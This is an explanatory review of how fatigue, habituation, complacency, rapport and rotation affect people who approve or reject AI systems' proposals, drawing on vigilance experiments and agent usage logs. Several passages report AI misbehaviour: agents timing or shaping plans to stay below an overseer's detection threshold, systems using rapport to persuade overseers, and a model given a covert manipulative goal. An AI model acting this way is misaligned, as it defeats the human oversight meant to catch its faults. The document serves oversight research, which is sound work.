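# Experiments on Fatigue, Rapport and Rotation among People Who Oversee AI Systems

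## What repeated-exposure experiments measure

In human oversight of an AI system, a person, called the overseer, judges the system's outputs or proposed actions and can reject them. Hospitals, lenders and public offices use it for automated decisions about people. Software developers use it for AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in many steps and pause for approval before some of them. Oversight works only if the overseer still reads carefully after hundreds or thousands of proposals. One suggested remedy when overseers stop reading carefully is rotation, the planned replacement of the person who judges a given AI.

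Researchers run repeated-exposure experiments to find out whether an overseer who has worked with the same AI for many sessions judges its proposals differently than he did in the first, and why. A session is a continuous period of judging, with a break of hours or days before the next. For example, an overseer might hold one session every working day, approving or rejecting a hundred proposals from the same AI. Most of the proposals are sound, and he makes a false approval when he accepts one he should have rejected. His tenure is the number of earlier sessions he has had with this AI, so on the twentieth day it is nineteen.

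### Five causes of change

Tiredness is the most familiar candidate explanation. It builds up while the overseer works and fades when he stops. It is also one suspected cause of the vigilance decrement, in which people become worse at detecting rare signals as a long watch goes on.

Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. For the overseer, the stimulus is a prompt that always appears in the same box and place, with the same two buttons. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper from the AI company Hugging Face and the research institute Data & Society, describes users who approve an agent's prompts over and over until they stop paying attention to what they approve. Developers call this approval fatigue, a term that doesn't distinguish tiredness from habituation.

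Complacency is reduced checking of a system because it has been reliable so far. It looks much like habituation to an observer, but it requires the system to have a good record. An overseer could still become habituated to the prompt of an AI that was visibly wrong in every tenth proposal, but would hardly become complacent.

Rapport, a sense of mutual understanding and goodwill that grows with contact, depends on conversation. An overseer will find little to like in an AI that only fills in forms, but much more in one whose messages explain each proposal, recall his earlier objections and thank him for corrections. He may then judge its proposals by how he feels about the AI rather than on their merits. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on her team's research at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) warns that a system might use its rapport with a user,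 or what it has learned during the relationship, to persuade him more effectively.

The remaining cause is better knowledge of the task. Overseers should perform better on the twentieth day than on the first, because they learn which mistakes this AI tends to make and where in a proposal to look for them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the opposite happens over longer periods, because people who keep using automation stop practising the underlying work and lose the skills that oversight requires. They consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines, and answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. They do not support either the objection or the answer with measurements of the same overseers over twenty days.

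The five causes act over different time scales and should respond to different remedies. The entries below are predictions based on how each cause works, not measured results.

| Cause | Builds up over | Does rest undo it? | Does a new task undo it? | Does a new overseer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Minutes to hours | Mostly | Partly, if the demands differ | Yes, until he tires as well |
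| Habituation | Dozens of prompts to weeks | Partly, and it soon returns | Yes, if the prompt looks different | Yes, if he has not worked with the same prompt elsewhere |
| Complacency | Days to weeks of good results | No | Only if the AI changes too | Yes, unless his predecessor tells him that the AI is always right |
| Rapport | Days to months of contact | Hardly | Only if the AI changes too | Yes |
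| Knowledge of the task | Days to months | No | It goes unused | It leaves with the old overseer |

Rotation is appealing because bringing in a new overseer is the only remedy that should work against all four harmful causes. It is also the only remedy that loses the old overseer's knowledge. If tiredness causes most of the harm, a longer break would be cheaper and would preserve that knowledge.

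Performance can also be poor on the twentieth day for reasons unrelated to repetition. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, describes several cases of failed oversight. In Poland, between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories of support, and advisers were allowed to change its classification. They had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated demands for the repayment of welfare benefits, many employees processed notices without proper review because management put volume before accuracy. This kind of pressure affects newcomers as much as veterans, so rotation would not remove it. If the pressure increases between the first day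 and the twentieth, a careless analyst will mistake its effects for fatigue.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose the overseer's employer knows which proposals were bad. On day 1 the overseer rejects 80% of the bad proposals and 10% of the good ones. On day 20 he rejects 60% of the bad ones, so his false approval rate has doubled from 20% to 40%. Whether he has become worse at telling bad proposals from good depends on how many good ones he now rejects.

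Signal detection theory, the standard psychological model of such judgements, assumes that every proposal gives the overseer some amount of evidence of a fault. The amounts vary around a higher average for bad proposals than for good ones, with the same spread. The two groups overlap, so the overseer has to pick a threshold, called the criterion, and reject any proposal with more evidence of a fault than that. The overseer's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages divided by the spread. It measures how well the overseer tells bad proposals from good ones, regardless of how ready he is to reject.

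If both groups follow a normal distribution, two percentages are enough to calculate it. With H for the share of bad proposals that he rejects and F for the share of good ones,

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z turns a proportion into the matching position on the standard normal curve. On day 1, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is about 2.12. His criterion, measured upwards from the average good proposal, is −z(F), or 1.28.

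Three overseers could all have arrived at 60% on day 20. The last column assumes that five of the day's hundred proposals are bad.

| | Bad proposals rejected | Good proposals rejected | d′ | Criterion | Rejections per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 1.28 | 13.5 |
| Day 20, more lenient | 60% | about 3% | 2.12 | 1.87 | about 6 |
| Day 20, discriminates less well | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 1.28 | 12.5 |
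| Day 20, approves a quarter unread | 60% | 7.5% | 1.69 | 1.44 | about 10 |

The lenient overseer sees the faults as clearly as ever and wants more evidence before he acts on them. The one who still rejects 10% of the good proposals has kept his standard of evidence and lost some of his ability to see faults. The overseer who approves a quarter of the proposals unread judges the rest exactly as he did on day 1, yet his d′ falls as well, since no one discriminates among proposals that he has not read. A lower d′ therefore does not prove that his judgement has decayed. The time he spends on each proposal would help to settle the matter. (Many papers measure the criterion from the midpoint between the two averages instead. On that scale it also rises for the overseer who discriminates less well, from 0.22 to 0.51, although he demands the same evidence as before.)

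Leniency is sometimes justified. If the AI improved so that 1.5% of its proposals were bad instead of 5%, an ideal judge who started with the day-1 criterion, and whose view of how serious each kind of error is had not changed, would raise that criterion by almost exactly the amount in the table. The judge would be right to miss a larger share of the bad proposals, because they would be so rare that strict checking would mostly catch good ones. This argument fails if the AI's good record is a poor guide to its next proposal. Mitchell and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent that can predict what an overseer is unlikely to inspect could choose its plans, explanations or timing to keep problematic behaviour below the threshold of detection.

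To monitor overseers in practice, Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how often a user disagrees with the agent, because a declining rate may mean growing acquiescence rather than a better agent. In the example, that rate falls by more than half for the lenient overseer and barely changes for the one who discriminates less well, so an employer who tracked only that rate would worry about the wrong overseer. They also suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, in the agent's output. Canaries measure only H, and all three of the day-20 overseers would catch 60% of them. An experiment needs known good proposals as well as known bad ones, and it needs the overseer's decision on both.

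### Fixed and rotated assignment

A study that brings each person in only once can measure a good deal about their first contact with a system, but nothing after it. EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI's suggested ratings beside them. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy dropped significantly, whatever their experience. This is good evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. It cannot show whether the same radiologists would be easier or harder to mislead after a month with the same system.

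A longer single session does not solve the problem either. Tiredness, habituation and complacency all grow over the hours while practice improves performance, and a single performance curve cannot separate these effects. Several sessions on different days help, because rest removes most of the tiredness. The informative comparison is between the first half hour of day 20 and the first half hour of day 1. A difference that remains after a night's sleep is unlikely to be ordinary within-session fatigue, though a week of short nights could produce one.

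If every overseer stays with the same AI throughout, even twenty sessions are not enough to isolate the effect of tenure, because tenure increases alongside everything else that changes over the month, including the difficulty of the proposals and the AI itself. Mitchell and colleagues point out that training can make this problem worse. Developers may treat approvals as evidence of success and train the AI on them, so a tired overseer's approvals could shape the system he judges later.

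Rotating people among AIs lets researchers separate the effects of working with a particular AI from the effects of repeating the task. Suppose three people judge the same proposals on day 20. Anna has spent nineteen sessions with this AI. Ben has spent nineteen sessions with a different AI that sends the same kind of proposals through the same prompt, and Clara has never done the work. Anna and Ben are equally used to the prompt, so if researchers assigned the AIs at random, a consistent difference between people like them reflects complacency about the particular AI's record, rapport with it, or knowledge of its habits. A difference between people like Ben and people like Clara reflects habituation and general experience of the task. To distinguish rapport from complacency, the researchers would need two versions of the AI with equally good records, one that converses with its overseer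 and one that does not.

Rotation can mean moving overseers between AIs or moving them off oversight for part of the month, and the two have different effects. If five overseers work with five AIs over twenty days, fixed assignment leaves each overseer with a tenure of nineteen earlier days with the same AI by the last day. If everyone moves to the next AI each morning, each person works with each AI on four days, and their tenure with any of them never exceeds three. This should limit rapport and complacency, but habituation should be as strong as before because each person still clicks through twenty days of identical prompts. Moving people to other work for part of the month reduces the number of prompts they see and gives them a change, but they return to an AI they already know and perhaps like. Where several people review the same proposal, rotation can also be complete, replacing all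 of them, or partial, replacing only some and keeping part of their knowledge in the review chain.

Overseers who rotate to a new AI also bring their habits with them. This is carryover, an effect of one experimental condition that persists into the next. If an overseer who grew lenient with one AI stays lenient with the next, rotation can look less effective than it is.

### Who has proposed rotation

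Mitchell and colleagues make the fullest case for rotation. They want organisations to move users between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, to prevent fatigue and "cognitive surrender", the habit of adopting an AI's answers with little scrutiny. They also recommend shifts that spread the oversight of high-stakes or long-running work over several people, so that overseers can rest. One advantage they claim for rotation is that it does not depend on the overseer's judgement in the moment. An overseer on a fixed schedule changes tasks even if he does not notice that he is tired.

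They also suggest that an organisation could respond to missed canaries with a break, a rotation or retraining. These three responses address different causes among the five, and a missed canary does not show which one the overseer needs. An employer who replaces people just after they have missed several canaries will also tend to see better results afterwards even if rotation does nothing, because some of those people were having an unlucky week. A fair comparison requires rotating people on a schedule fixed in advance or by lot.

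Official advice is consistent with this. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes rotating operators across tasks to avoid habituation. It lists this next to periodic tests of how operators decide without the system's support. Elsewhere, it addresses tiredness with a maximum workload for each shift and "cool-down" periods after high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. It also lists regularly injecting simulated anomalies. EDPS gives no interval for the rotation and cites no trial of it.

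Both proposals concern a person who moves between tasks, and both are based on fatigue, habituation or passive reliance. Neither presents rotation as a defence against an AI that wins its overseer over. Support for that use has to come from research on influence. Gausen said that influence accumulates with time and can increase over repeated exposure. If this holds for overseers, it is a reason to keep each person's tenure short. She offered it as a reason to measure influence in human trials and gave no figure for how fast influence grows. She also argued for such trials on the grounds that automated tests can detect persuasive arguments in a model's responses, but how well those arguments work depends on the user, the length of the interaction and the context. That argument applies to rotation too.

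No experiment seems to have tested rotating the people who oversee a persuasive language model. One preprint search and one web search in October 2026 found none. Two searches could miss a paper, particularly one that uses different terms, but Mitchell and colleagues also call for future work to design and evaluate measures like theirs.

The nearest experiments in that search come from Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). The researchers gave a model a covert goal and had it talk to participants. In one condition they also told it to use specific manipulative cues; in another they left the means open. A control group made its decisions from static information cards. The researchers counted the manipulative cues in the model's output and separately measured the effect on participants. A test of rotation could reuse much of this design, including the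 separate measures, but it would have to vary how long each person had already dealt with the model instead of varying the model's instructions.

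## Vigilance over a long watch

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were trained and motivated, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for research, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to find how long a shift should be. His work began the systematic study of vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare signals over a long period. This research is relevant to overseeing AI systems because overseers also have to notice rare exceptions in mostly unremarkable material.

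### The clock test

In the clock test Mackworth published in 1948, a six-inch pointer moved round a blank white face in equal steps, one every second. Occasionally the pointer skipped a step, and the participant had to report it. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, whereas Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. Both would be right if each half-hour's skips fell within 20 minutes. At either rate, no more than about one movement in a hundred was a skip.

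Participants who watched for two hours without a break began to miss more skips after the first half-hour and did not recover. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the US National Academies, puts the drop at about 10% after 30 minutes, with a slower decline over the rest of the session. Other participants watched for half an hour, rested for half an hour and watched for another half-hour. According to Shalev, the break fully restored their performance. In later experiments with other tasks, performance typically stopped declining after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the decline came in the first 15.

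A break much shorter than the watch can keep detection high. Bergum and Lehr (1963), in *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables*, ran 14 experiments with about 600 National Guard trainees in Texas. Each trainee sat in a soundproof booth, watched a ring of 20 red lamps light up in turn, and pressed a button when one failed to light. In one experiment, 20 trainees watched for 90 minutes without a pause, while 20 others left the booth for ten minutes between half-hours. Detection fell and stayed low among those who had no breaks. It stayed high and almost constant among those who did, and this happened again when Bergum and Lehr cut the lamp failures from 24 an hour to six. The trainees returned to the same booth and lamps after each break, so they needed neither a new task nor a replacement.

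A second watcher helped if the two could discuss the signals. Pairs who pooled their detections stayed at a high level for the full 90 minutes, but pairs who could chat about anything except the signals declined much as solitary trainees did. Part of the advantage comes from having two chances to catch each signal. If two people each independently catch 70% of the signals, together they catch 91%. In two further experiments, however, partners who shared a booth tended to do well or badly together (their scores had correlations of 0.71 and 0.77), so a second reviewer may add less than this calculation suggests.

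### Supervising automation

Unlike the clock and lamp experiments, a drone simulation at the University of Central Florida gave people recommendations to check, which is closer to the overseer's job. After about an hour of training, 131 psychology students each supervised four simulated aircraft for two hours. Software analysed the pictures from the aircraft and recommended an answer, which the student had to confirm or change before the picture expired. In the harder of two picture tasks, the software put red boxes around the tanks it classified as enemies and recommended whether to authorise a strike. Enemy and friendly tanks differed only slightly in shape. The easier task was to check a count of green diamonds. The researchers randomly assigned students to software that was right either 87% or 60% of the time.

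With the less reliable software, accuracy on the tank task was fairly stable for 45 minutes, declined over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes, perhaps because the students could see on the map that the flight was nearly over. The drop from the first quarter-hour to the lowest point had an effect size of almost 2, where 0.8 counts as large. With the more reliable software, the students' accuracy dropped for a shorter period, between 60 and 90 minutes, and recovered sooner. Their accuracy on the diamond task was unsteady in the first hour and close to its starting level for most of the second. Each student saw only seven to nine pictures of each kind per quarter-hour, which may explain some of the unevenness.

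On the tank task, tired students agreed with the software less often, particularly when it was poor. The researchers had expected them to agree more often to save effort. At first the students confirmed the software's recommendations more often than its accuracy warranted, but by the end they confirmed them too rarely. The researchers suggest that tired students stopped evaluating the software because doing so was extra work. An employer who tracked disagreement, as Mitchell and colleagues propose, would have seen it rise and might have concluded that the students were becoming more careful.

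These results do not establish that tired people generally reject more of what an AI proposes. The students could ignore the software and judge the picture themselves. A person who approves an agent's commands often can't do the equivalent, and the easiest option is to click "approve". The researchers also scored accuracy as the share of all decisions that were correct, without separate rates for good and bad recommendations, so their figures do not separate a loss of sensitivity from a change of criterion. The software's mistakes were also not rare, occurring in at least 13% of cases.

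### When bad proposals are rare

A skipped step on the clock is gone within a second, whereas a proposal waits until the overseer deals with it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same contrast between vigilance tasks and X-ray screening, where the image stays up until the reader moves on. Visual search experiments therefore match most approval work more closely than vigilance tasks do.

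Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. When half of the displays contained a tool, searchers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% contained one, they missed 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. They also became much quicker to answer that no tool was there. In a later version with realistic X-ray images of luggage, searchers missed 46% of targets when targets were rare.

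This low-prevalence effect also occurs among experts. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that mammographers tested by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a test where it was common. Detection also depends on how often each kind of target appears. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in a game whose players looked for 78 different illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An overseer who reliably catches an AI's everyday errors may still miss kinds he has rarely seen.

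Most of the effect comes from a shift in the criterion, which is how much evidence searchers require before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Searchers required much more evidence when targets were rare (a standardised difference of 1.80), but their sensitivity did not change reliably (0.13, with a confidence interval that included zero). In most of the low-prevalence conditions, 2% to 5% of trials had a target, which is about the share of bad proposals in the previous section's example. The true shift in criterion may be smaller than 1.80, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

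Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when searchers learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Overseers seldom get such prompt feedback, so laboratory results may exaggerate how much they shift. In some tasks without feedback, people shift the opposite way and start to count borderline cases as well when true cases become scarce.

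Feedback can also help if it comes with frequent targets. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which Wolfe's group inserted short blocks with many targets and immediate feedback into a long search where targets were rare. Searchers became readier to report a target and stayed that way when targets became rare again. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors mainly to detect failing judgement. Planting those errors in bursts and revealing the answers immediately might also keep an overseer's criterion for reporting an error from rising.

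Some misses happen because people respond too quickly. People respond faster and miss more when targets are rare, but *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, a 2007 paper by Fleck and Mitroff, reports that these misses are easy to reduce by letting people correct their responses. For an overseer, that would mean a short delay between his approval and the AI's action, with a button to withdraw the approval.

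### Why watchers miss more as time passes

Psychologists still disagree about the cause of the vigilance decrement. Most researchers in the field favour resource theory, according to which sustained attention is hard work and uses up particular mental resources faster than they recover. According to underload theories, the task is too monotonous to hold anyone's attention, so the mind wanders. A third explanation is that watchers see the signals as well as before but learn how rare they are and require stronger evidence before reporting one, much as Wolfe's searchers did. These explanations lead to different predictions about the effects of breaks and rotation.

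| Explanation | A rest, then the same AI | A switch to another AI | A new overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhausted resources | Restores performance | Helps only if the work draws on different resources | Starts fresh, then tires in his turn |
| Underload and mind-wandering | Helps if it breaks the monotony | Helps while the change is interesting | Attentive until he gets bored |
| Higher criterion | Little effect, as he still expects few faults | Depends on how often the other AI is wrong | Helps until he learns how rare faults are |

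There is strong evidence that people adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a signal as a watch goes on. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reviews many experiments in which false alarms fell along with correct detections while d′, the measure of sensitivity, stayed about the same. Sensitivity fell mainly in demanding tasks, where signals were hard to distinguish, events came in quick succession or people had to hold information in memory. Reading an agent's long, technical proposals could well be just as demanding, though the experiments used much simpler material.

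But a higher criterion for reporting signals does not easily explain why breaks work so well. Ten minutes outside the booth did not make signals more common, and the trainees had already learned how rare they were. However, Bergum and Lehr analysed only correct detections and response times, so the trainees may have come back more willing to press the button rather than better at seeing the signal.

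It is also unclear how long expectations last. The review chapter cites several experiments in which people who had practised with frequent signals later did better, whatever the new signal rate. Bergum and Lehr moved 80 trainees between high and low signal rates and found no significant carryover. If carryover does occur, an overseer who has just worked with an error-prone AI would judge a reliable one better than a colleague who has seen only good proposals.

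Several results favour underload, because watchers improved without rest. In one version of Mackworth's clock test, participants also had to wait for instructions by telephone. The wait made them worse overall, but their performance rose sharply when a message after an hour urged them to try harder. Bergum and Lehr's trainees did better throughout a 135-minute watch if an officer or sergeant visited about four times. Trainees who knew when the watch would end detected 18% more signals in the final period than in the one before. People whose mental resources were exhausted should not be able to improve on request. The drone researchers, who lean towards resource theory, answer that extra effort can temporarily make up for a shortage of resources. But the students in their study rated the workload as low and still lost much of their engagement, which fits underload at least as well.

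Making the work more complicated does not reliably offset the effects of monotony. The review chapter describes experiments in which people watched between six and 36 sources of signals for hours with little or no decline in performance, though they missed many signals throughout. In another experiment, people watched three displays at once, and their performance declined from the first signal.

Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, tested resource theory by changing what people did during an interruption. Participants watched for small ovals that appeared slightly further from the centre of a screen than usual, a task hard enough to produce a decrement within minutes. They completed two blocks, had an interruption of less than two minutes, and then completed another block. In the first experiment, 266 students spent the interruption resting, continuing the task or spotting a rare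 letter. Sensitivity, measured with an index similar to d′, improved among those who rested. It fell by almost the same amount among those who switched to letters and those who continued the task.

A second experiment, with 521 students, added two memory tasks, one with letters and one with positions on the screen. According to resource theory, rest should help most, followed by the letter task, because it overlapped least with the watch, and carrying on should help least. The results came out in that order. The sensitivity index, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.860 to 0.913 for students who rested and fell from 0.874 to 0.831 for those who carried on. The changes in the other three groups lay in between, and none was statistically significant.

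Helton and Russell calculate that chance alone would produce an order that fits the theory only 1.7% of the time. But most of that improbability comes from rest ranking first and carrying on ranking last. Given those two places, the letter memory task has a one in three chance of coming next. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a real rest restores sensitivity, which a change of criterion cannot explain, but weak evidence about which resources run out. It also does not refute underload. Helton and Russell doubt that a countdown on a screen is more stimulating than a memory task, but concede that people may have daydreamed while they rested.

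For overseers, the most useful result is the failed switch to letters in the first experiment, though the same switch did less harm in the second. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating users between tasks to prevent fatigue, but if the next task is checking another AI's proposals, it may give much less relief than a break.

### Watching an AI

All of these experiments either predate today's AI agents or used simpler systems. A literature search in October 2026 found no vigilance experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which people monitored an AI, though a single search could easily miss some. The closest recent evidence is *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which collects users' own accounts of how they oversee AI agents.

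The work these users described hardly resembles a radar watch. Their attention often moved elsewhere while the agent worked, and some wanted an agent for that reason. They said that how closely they checked depended on the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. As long as the final result worked, they could keep approving actions, or repeatedly tell the agent to fix a problem, without following what it was doing. One user said that giving up coding tools would mean falling behind the people who used them, and rest would not change that. People are also poor at reporting their own attention, and nobody measured how many faults these users missed.

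The vigilance results apply best to overseers who sit at a queue and judge one proposal after another. They apply less well to someone who starts an agent, does other work and returns every 20 minutes, because that person isn't keeping a continuous watch. The low-prevalence effect can still affect both kinds of overseer, since both find that the agent's work is nearly always fine.

### Relief within a shift

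The experiments support short watches with real breaks for an overseer at a queue. Half an hour is a sensible starting point, although the drone students lasted longer and people on harder tasks declined within minutes. If the AI cannot wait during a break, a colleague can take over. Bergum and Lehr tested a similar arrangement in their last experiment, where two trainees shared a 150-minute watch. Each took four ten-minute breaks, timed so that one of them was always watching the lamps, and their joint detection fell only slightly. The experiment had no group that watched alone without breaks, so it cannot show how much the arrangement helped.

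Relief of this kind does not reduce the number of days an overseer works with the same AI. If two overseers take turns every half-hour with one AI for 20 working days, neither ever watches for long, but by the last day each has worked with it on 19 earlier days and has had ample time to come to trust or like it. If their employer instead replaces them every Monday and has each newcomer work through the day without a break, nobody has more than four earlier days with the AI, yet every newcomer may be missing more by mid-morning than the overseers who took turns. The watches in these experiments lasted from a few minutes to several hours, and none of the experiments compared people who had worked with the same system for different numbers of days. The experiments give good reason to relieve an overseer during a shift, but no evidence on whether the overseer should return to the same AI the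 next day.

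## Approving AI actions hundreds of times

Many people who oversee AI agents answer the same kind of prompt again and again over many days, rather than keeping a long watch. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for the user's approval by default before it runs a command or changes a file. The user can also switch on full automatic approval.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions ran roughly 20% of them on full automatic approval, where a session is one run of the agent. At about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

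### Two readings of the usage logs

These figures could mean that oversight decays because users tire of reading prompts after hundreds of harmless ones and turn them off. Anthropic prefers a different explanation, that users change how they oversee the agent. New users check each action in advance and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic therefore advises against rules that require a person to approve every action, because they would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion is still plausible for software, which users can test and review before they release it.

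The rise in interruptions supports Anthropic's explanation less than it seems to. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it. Once he turns off the approval prompts, he can object only by interrupting, so he will interrupt more even if he is no more attentive.

Experienced users may also have longer turns. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and includes ratings of each user's expertise at the task. An instruction from a novice typically led to about five actions by the agent, and one from an expert to about twelve. Expertise at a task is not the same as tenure, but if turns grew as much with tenure, interruptions would fall from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions, even though the share of turns interrupted rises from 5% to 9%.

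Users don't always interrupt an agent because they have caught a fault. Anthropic had its own model classify the reasons for interruptions. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and the user already had enough help to continue alone in 7%.

Comparing newcomers with experienced users in the logs also means comparing different people. Suppose a fifth of newcomers always approve everything automatically and the rest never do. If people in the first group are 2.7 times as likely to keep using the agent for 750 sessions, they will make up 40% of the users who get that far, even though nobody has changed their behaviour. Anthropic published its figures on 18 February 2026, and they cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users probably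 differ from casual ones in their jobs, skills and patience with prompts.

Their work may differ too. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while users did more data analysis and writing and spent more time running software. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some users may simply be changing a default setting to one they prefer.

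The published figures don't show which actions users should have stopped, or how often new and experienced users stopped those actions. Researchers would need both to choose between the two explanations.

The share of prompts that users accept has the same limitation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of prompts and warns of approval fatigue. In the first section's example, the overseer accepted 86.5% of proposals on day 1 and about 94% after he had become lenient, so a rate of 93% could be a sign that users have become lenient too. But a user who read every prompt and refused only the bad actions would also accept 93% if 7% of the actions were bad.

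### What users say about the prompts

Users' own accounts give more support to decay. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipped review when short of time. The researchers conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

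Some users stop reading prompts because there are too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and identifies the user's review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. Users accepted this risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. People file such reports when something has gone wrong, so the numbers do not measure how often automatic approval causes harm.

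In 31 of the reports, some of which also involved automatic approval, the prompt did not give the user the information he needed. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but a user who approves it authorises whatever code the script contains. He would have to open the script to see what it does, however carefully he read the prompt.

Prompts like this are common. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some products ask only whether to allow the action, and most prompts show the raw command on a single line, which people without technical training usually cannot judge. Products tend to show more when the agent edits a file or asks for approval of a whole plan. Approving a plan replaces many separate prompts, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed the agent would do what the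 plan said.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis by Michael and Roesner of 21 research proposals and five commercial agents. They found that users often have to choose between repeated approval and automated review whose workings they cannot see. A user who approves quickly under these conditions may be tired, habituated, rushed or unable to judge the action.

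### Habituation to security warnings

The best controlled evidence on repetition itself comes from computer security warnings, an older kind of prompt. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) studied the same 15 people on five consecutive days. Each day the participants lay in a brain scanner and rated how severe warnings were, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They saw each of 40 warnings four times a day, for three seconds each time. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half appeared in four versions each day: with a symbol, on a red background, jiggling or zooming.

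The researchers mixed in pictures of ordinary software, including 20 new ones every day. Tiredness should weaken people's responses to both new and repeated pictures, whereas habituation should weaken only responses to the repeated ones. Comparing the responses let the researchers separate the effects of tiredness and habituation, which are mixed together in usage logs.

The participants looked less at the warnings as the week went on. They averaged 9.1 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one point) per warning on day 1, 8.1 on days 2 and 3, 7.7 on day 4 and 7.4 on day 5. More than half of the decline occurred by day 2. The scans also showed weaker responses to repeated warnings, both within each day and across the week. An earlier imaging study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, found a large drop in activity in the brain's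 visual processing areas at the second exposure.

A night without warnings undid part of the habituation. Vance and colleagues estimate that people made about 0.25 fewer fixations with each repetition, which added up to about 0.76 by the fourth showing of the day. They regained 0.37 overnight, roughly half of that, so the losses accumulated over the week. The researchers also report that people recovered less overnight as the week went on, but the evidence is weak. The brain scans showed no reliable trend, and the researchers report a p-value below 0.05 for the eye movements, but their printed test statistic (χ² = 2.64) corresponds to about 0.10.

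People need less time to take in a warning they recognise, so fewer fixations do not necessarily mean worse judgement. The danger is that a prompt may look familiar when the action being approved is new. Vance and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, who showed people the same message many times in quick succession and then changed its content. Only 14% noticed the change immediately.

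Changing a warning's appearance slowed habituation but did not prevent it. According to eye-tracking estimates, fixations on varied warnings fell about a third more slowly within a day than fixations on unchanging ones, and about a fifth more slowly across the week. Attention did not recover any better overnight with varied warnings than with unchanging ones.

A second experiment tested whether people acted on warnings in daily life. For three weeks, participants installed apps on their own mobile devices and saw an average of 4.7 privacy warnings a day, about a hundred in total. The rate at which people heeded the warnings fell substantially among those who saw unchanging ones. It fell more slowly among those who saw varied warnings and was still high after three weeks. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), a press release from the researchers' university,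 puts the benefit at "20 percent more of the time", which could mean 20 percentage points or a fifth more.

This result may not be due to variety alone. The researchers had chosen the four versions because they held attention best in earlier tests, so a warning that was always red and always jiggled might have worked nearly as well. Adherence, like H in the first section, can also rise either because people read more closely or because they refuse more of everything.

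### Checking less after repeated success

An AI's good record gives people a further reason to check less. One of the 12 regular AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* checked the system's work at first, then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some users chose to check less because they thought further checking was not worth the time. Others did not realise they were checking less until the AI made a mistake, such as citing an article that did not exist.

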